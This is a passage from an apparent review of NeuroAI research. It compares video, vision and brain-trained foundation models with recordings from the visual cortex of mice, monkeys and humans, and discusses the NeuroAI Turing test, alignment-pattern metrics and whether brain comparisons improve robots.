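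The match was best at the first denoising step, when the future second is still mostly noise and Helios has not yet narrowed it to one outcome. Bang and colleagues relate this to theories in which groups of neurons represent a range of possibilities. But their dataset contains only one response per clip, with no record of how it changed over time, so it can't show that the cortex was looking ahead at any given moment. They also report that models such as V-JEPA 2 matched the visual cortex better than Helios did, although the gap narrowed in higher visual areas.

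In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) studied prediction across eye movements over still pictures. The eye jumps from point to point and sees only a small area sharply at each stop. They cut 91-pixel glimpses from photographs along eye paths generated by a model of human gaze, then trained networks to predict the features of the next glimpse. The networks learned that tiles tend to go with sinks and that looking up from a beach usually reveals sky. Networks with a memory could also recall the input they had received earlier at a given location in the same picture.

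In higher visual areas, the best of these networks matched human fMRI responses better than networks trained to name objects or predict captions, and better than a large set of existing vision models. However, the best network did not receive the direction of the eye movement. Adding this information helped networks learn where things are, but reduced their match to the brain or had mixed effects. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a model becomes more brain-like once it takes account of its own actions, because the networks followed ready-made eye paths and did not choose where to look.

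### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

A noise ceiling is the score a perfect copy of one particular animal would get. But monkeys also differ from each other, and a model of the species should not have to match one monkey better than another monkey does. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the field judge models against this match between animals. It starts from the premise that the embodied Turing test judges only behaviour, and that very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour.

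Let $M$ be any measure of the difference between two sets of responses, $X_i$ the responses of animal $i$, and $X_m$ those of the model. Researchers collect two sets of differences,

$$\Delta_{\text{animals}} = \{M(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{M(X_m, X_i)\}.$$

The model passes if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the two sets and the model's differences are not systematically larger. A model of a whole animal must also match its behaviour in the same way, while a model of a single brain area can be tested on that area alone. Suppose another monkey's neurons predict the first monkey's with a score of 0.55. The hypothetical model that scored 0.5 is then 91% of the way to passing, although it explains only a quarter of the explainable variation.

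By this standard, some older benchmarks leave models little room to improve. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal score in the part of the monkey cortex that recognises objects, and in the mouse visual cortex. Models fall far short in the monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex during Mental-Pong, and in human hearing and language. Feather and colleagues suggest that researchers focus on the areas where models fail.

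One objection is that noisy recordings make the test too easy, because they make animals look less alike. Feather and colleagues agree, but see this as a fault of the data set and a reason to collect more data. Another problem is having too few animals. With two monkeys, the test compares two animal-to-animal differences with two model-to-animal differences. Four numbers can be divided into two pairs in only six ways, so the lowest possible p-value is one in six, and the statistical test could never reject a model at the usual 5% level. The verdict would depend entirely on comparing the averages. A further objection is that researchers will tune their models to the score. The reply is that the framework works with any measure, so researchers can use several, and that existing scores have mostly levelled off or fallen.

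### Models trained on brain recordings

Researchers can also train a network directly on neural recordings, without starting from a theory. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained the shared core of a network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in the visual cortex of eight mice watching video. Other parts of the network account for where each mouse was looking, whether it was running and how wide its pupils were. For a new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the other parts.

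To score above 0.65 on new videos for every new mouse, models with the frozen core needed less than half an hour of recordings per mouse, while models trained from scratch needed more than an hour. The core also improved predictions of neural responses to moving dots and striped patterns, although it had trained only on natural videos. In the mouse whose visual cortex the MICrONS project mapped, the model identified the anatomical types of neurons from how they responded to video.

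*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva et al., 2026) scaled this up to 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Its network can predict neural activity from video, forecast it from past activity, or use it to infer how fast the mouse is running and where it is looking. More data improved performance on every task, but enlarging the network beyond about 80 million weights mostly didn't help. Given one second of past activity, the 80-million-weight network forecast the next second with a correlation of 0.25, which rose to 0.34 when it was also given the video. A network almost four times as large scored the same with and without video. Unlike language models, which have improved a great deal by growing, models of the mouse cortex seem to be limited by the amount of recorded data.

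*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts human fMRI responses to video, sound and text. It uses features from existing AI models, including V-JEPA 2 for the video. The researchers used more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 720 people and kept most of the people for testing. The model predicted a group's average response better than a typical member's recording did. In simulations of classic experiments, it reproduced the known brain areas for faces, places, bodies and written words.

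A model like this can stand in for a brain in an experiment, which saves money and animals. It is less clear whether it explains anything. In *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), an interview, Nayebi imagines someone fitting a transformer to recordings from the retina. The transformer might predict new responses very well, yet contain nothing that corresponds to the retina's cell types. Wang and colleagues' mouse model does somewhat better, since its description of each neuron reflects the neuron's anatomy. But the mice in both projects watched a screen with their heads fixed, and Willeke and colleagues note that the only behaviour in their data is spontaneous, such as running on a wheel, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how a brain handles objects.

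### Seeing what an animal sees

The videos in these experiments are mostly made by and for people. The Transmitter's *Seeing the world as animals do* proposes using video generators to show researchers, and eventually their models, what an animal would see. An animal's view depends on its surroundings, body and way of moving. A rat sees the forest from near the ground with eyes on the sides of its head. A tree shrew of about the same size darts through branches, so it sees the same forest quite differently.

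A video generator could take field notes as a text prompt, along with photographs of the habitat. A second model, trained on recordings of the animal's movements, would steer the virtual camera. Together they would produce continuous video like what the animal sees, which is very hard to film in the wild. The Transmitter acknowledges that current generators are hard to control and sometimes break the laws of physics.

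Video generators look more promising for simulating how the ground streams past a running rat than for simulating collisions, because the ground's apparent motion depends mainly on geometry, which generators handle better. Footage from cameras worn by real animals, such as the dogs and cats in EgoPet, could be used to check the generated video. But the generators learned from video shot at human height, so they have to extrapolate to produce a rat's view, and ordinary cameras do not record the ultraviolet light that mice can see.

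### What a high score leaves open

If very different models score equally well, the score cannot show which one works like the brain. Höfling and colleagues found that, with a linear fit, the best models reached or passed the brain-to-brain score in almost every visual area. They attribute this to the fit's flexibility, because a rich enough set of features can be reweighted to imitate many different systems. For example, a good model of the primary visual cortex should predict that area well and higher areas less well, since the higher areas compute things that the primary cortex does not. With a linear fit, V-JEPA 2 matched both about equally.

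They therefore devised a stricter test that looks at how a brain area relates to all the others. Let $\phi$ be the activity of one area or one model layer, and $\psi^1, \dots, \psi^N$ the activity of $N$ areas in another person. The alignment pattern is the list of scores

$$\alpha(\phi) = [\,M(\phi, \psi^1), \dots, M(\phi, \psi^N)\,],$$

where $M$ now measures similarity. A model layer that claims to represent an area should have the same pattern as that area. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one person's primary visual cortex scores 0.8 for another person's primary visual cortex, 0.4 for a middle area and 0.2 for a motion area. A model layer that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85 matches the primary visual cortex just as well, but its pattern correlates with the real one at −0.65.

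The patterns were very similar from person to person, and no model matched them as closely as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, which had led the ordinary ranking, were no longer among the top models for most areas. This result came from representational similarity analysis, which uses no fitted weights and measures whether the same pairs of clips produce similar responses in a model and a brain. Höfling and colleagues conclude that an ordinary score is enough to show that a model is useful for predicting brain responses, but not that it computes in the same way as the brain.

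The argument for using video models as models of the brain is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so a model that can do everything an animal does should end up resembling the animal's brain. Höfling and colleagues doubt this, citing recent evidence that vision models have kept improving at their tasks without becoming better matches to the brain. The best test of the argument would be physical tasks, where models are still far from animals' abilities.

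### From the brain back to the robot

So far, AI has helped neuroscience more than neuroscience has helped AI. R3M and VC-1 were used for robots before anyone compared them with monkeys, and Feather and colleagues credit the largest gains in predicting neurons' responses to advances in AI. There are few examples of a brain comparison improving an agent with a body, and none of the robot systems in the previous section depended on one.

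The nearest case is a simulated rat. In the lecture, Nayebi describes earlier work showing that contrastive networks match the mouse visual cortex better than networks trained on labelled pictures. Contrastive training needs no labels, and teaches a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and different features to different pictures. The researchers then used each kind of network as the visual system of a virtual rodent in a maze task, and the contrastive version earned more reward. The training method that better matched the mouse brain therefore also worked better in a simulated body. But engineers were already adopting contrastive training for other reasons, and the virtual rodent has never been built as a physical robot.

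Bang and colleagues amplified one layer at a time in Helios, a video generation model. Five observers tended to prefer the videos made by amplifying the layers that best matched the visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.75 across eight layers. The researchers did not test whether the preferred videos had better physics or would help a robot.

Touch, which most robot policies still lack, may be a better opportunity. Nayebi reports on networks that learned to recognise 117 categories of object from the forces on simulated whiskers sweeping over them. Networks with feedback connections in their early layers recognised objects best and were the best match to the part of the mouse cortex that handles whisker signals. On the one data set available, they matched it almost as well as the mice's brains matched each other. Engineers could try the same architecture for processing signals from force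 sensors in a robot's fingertips.
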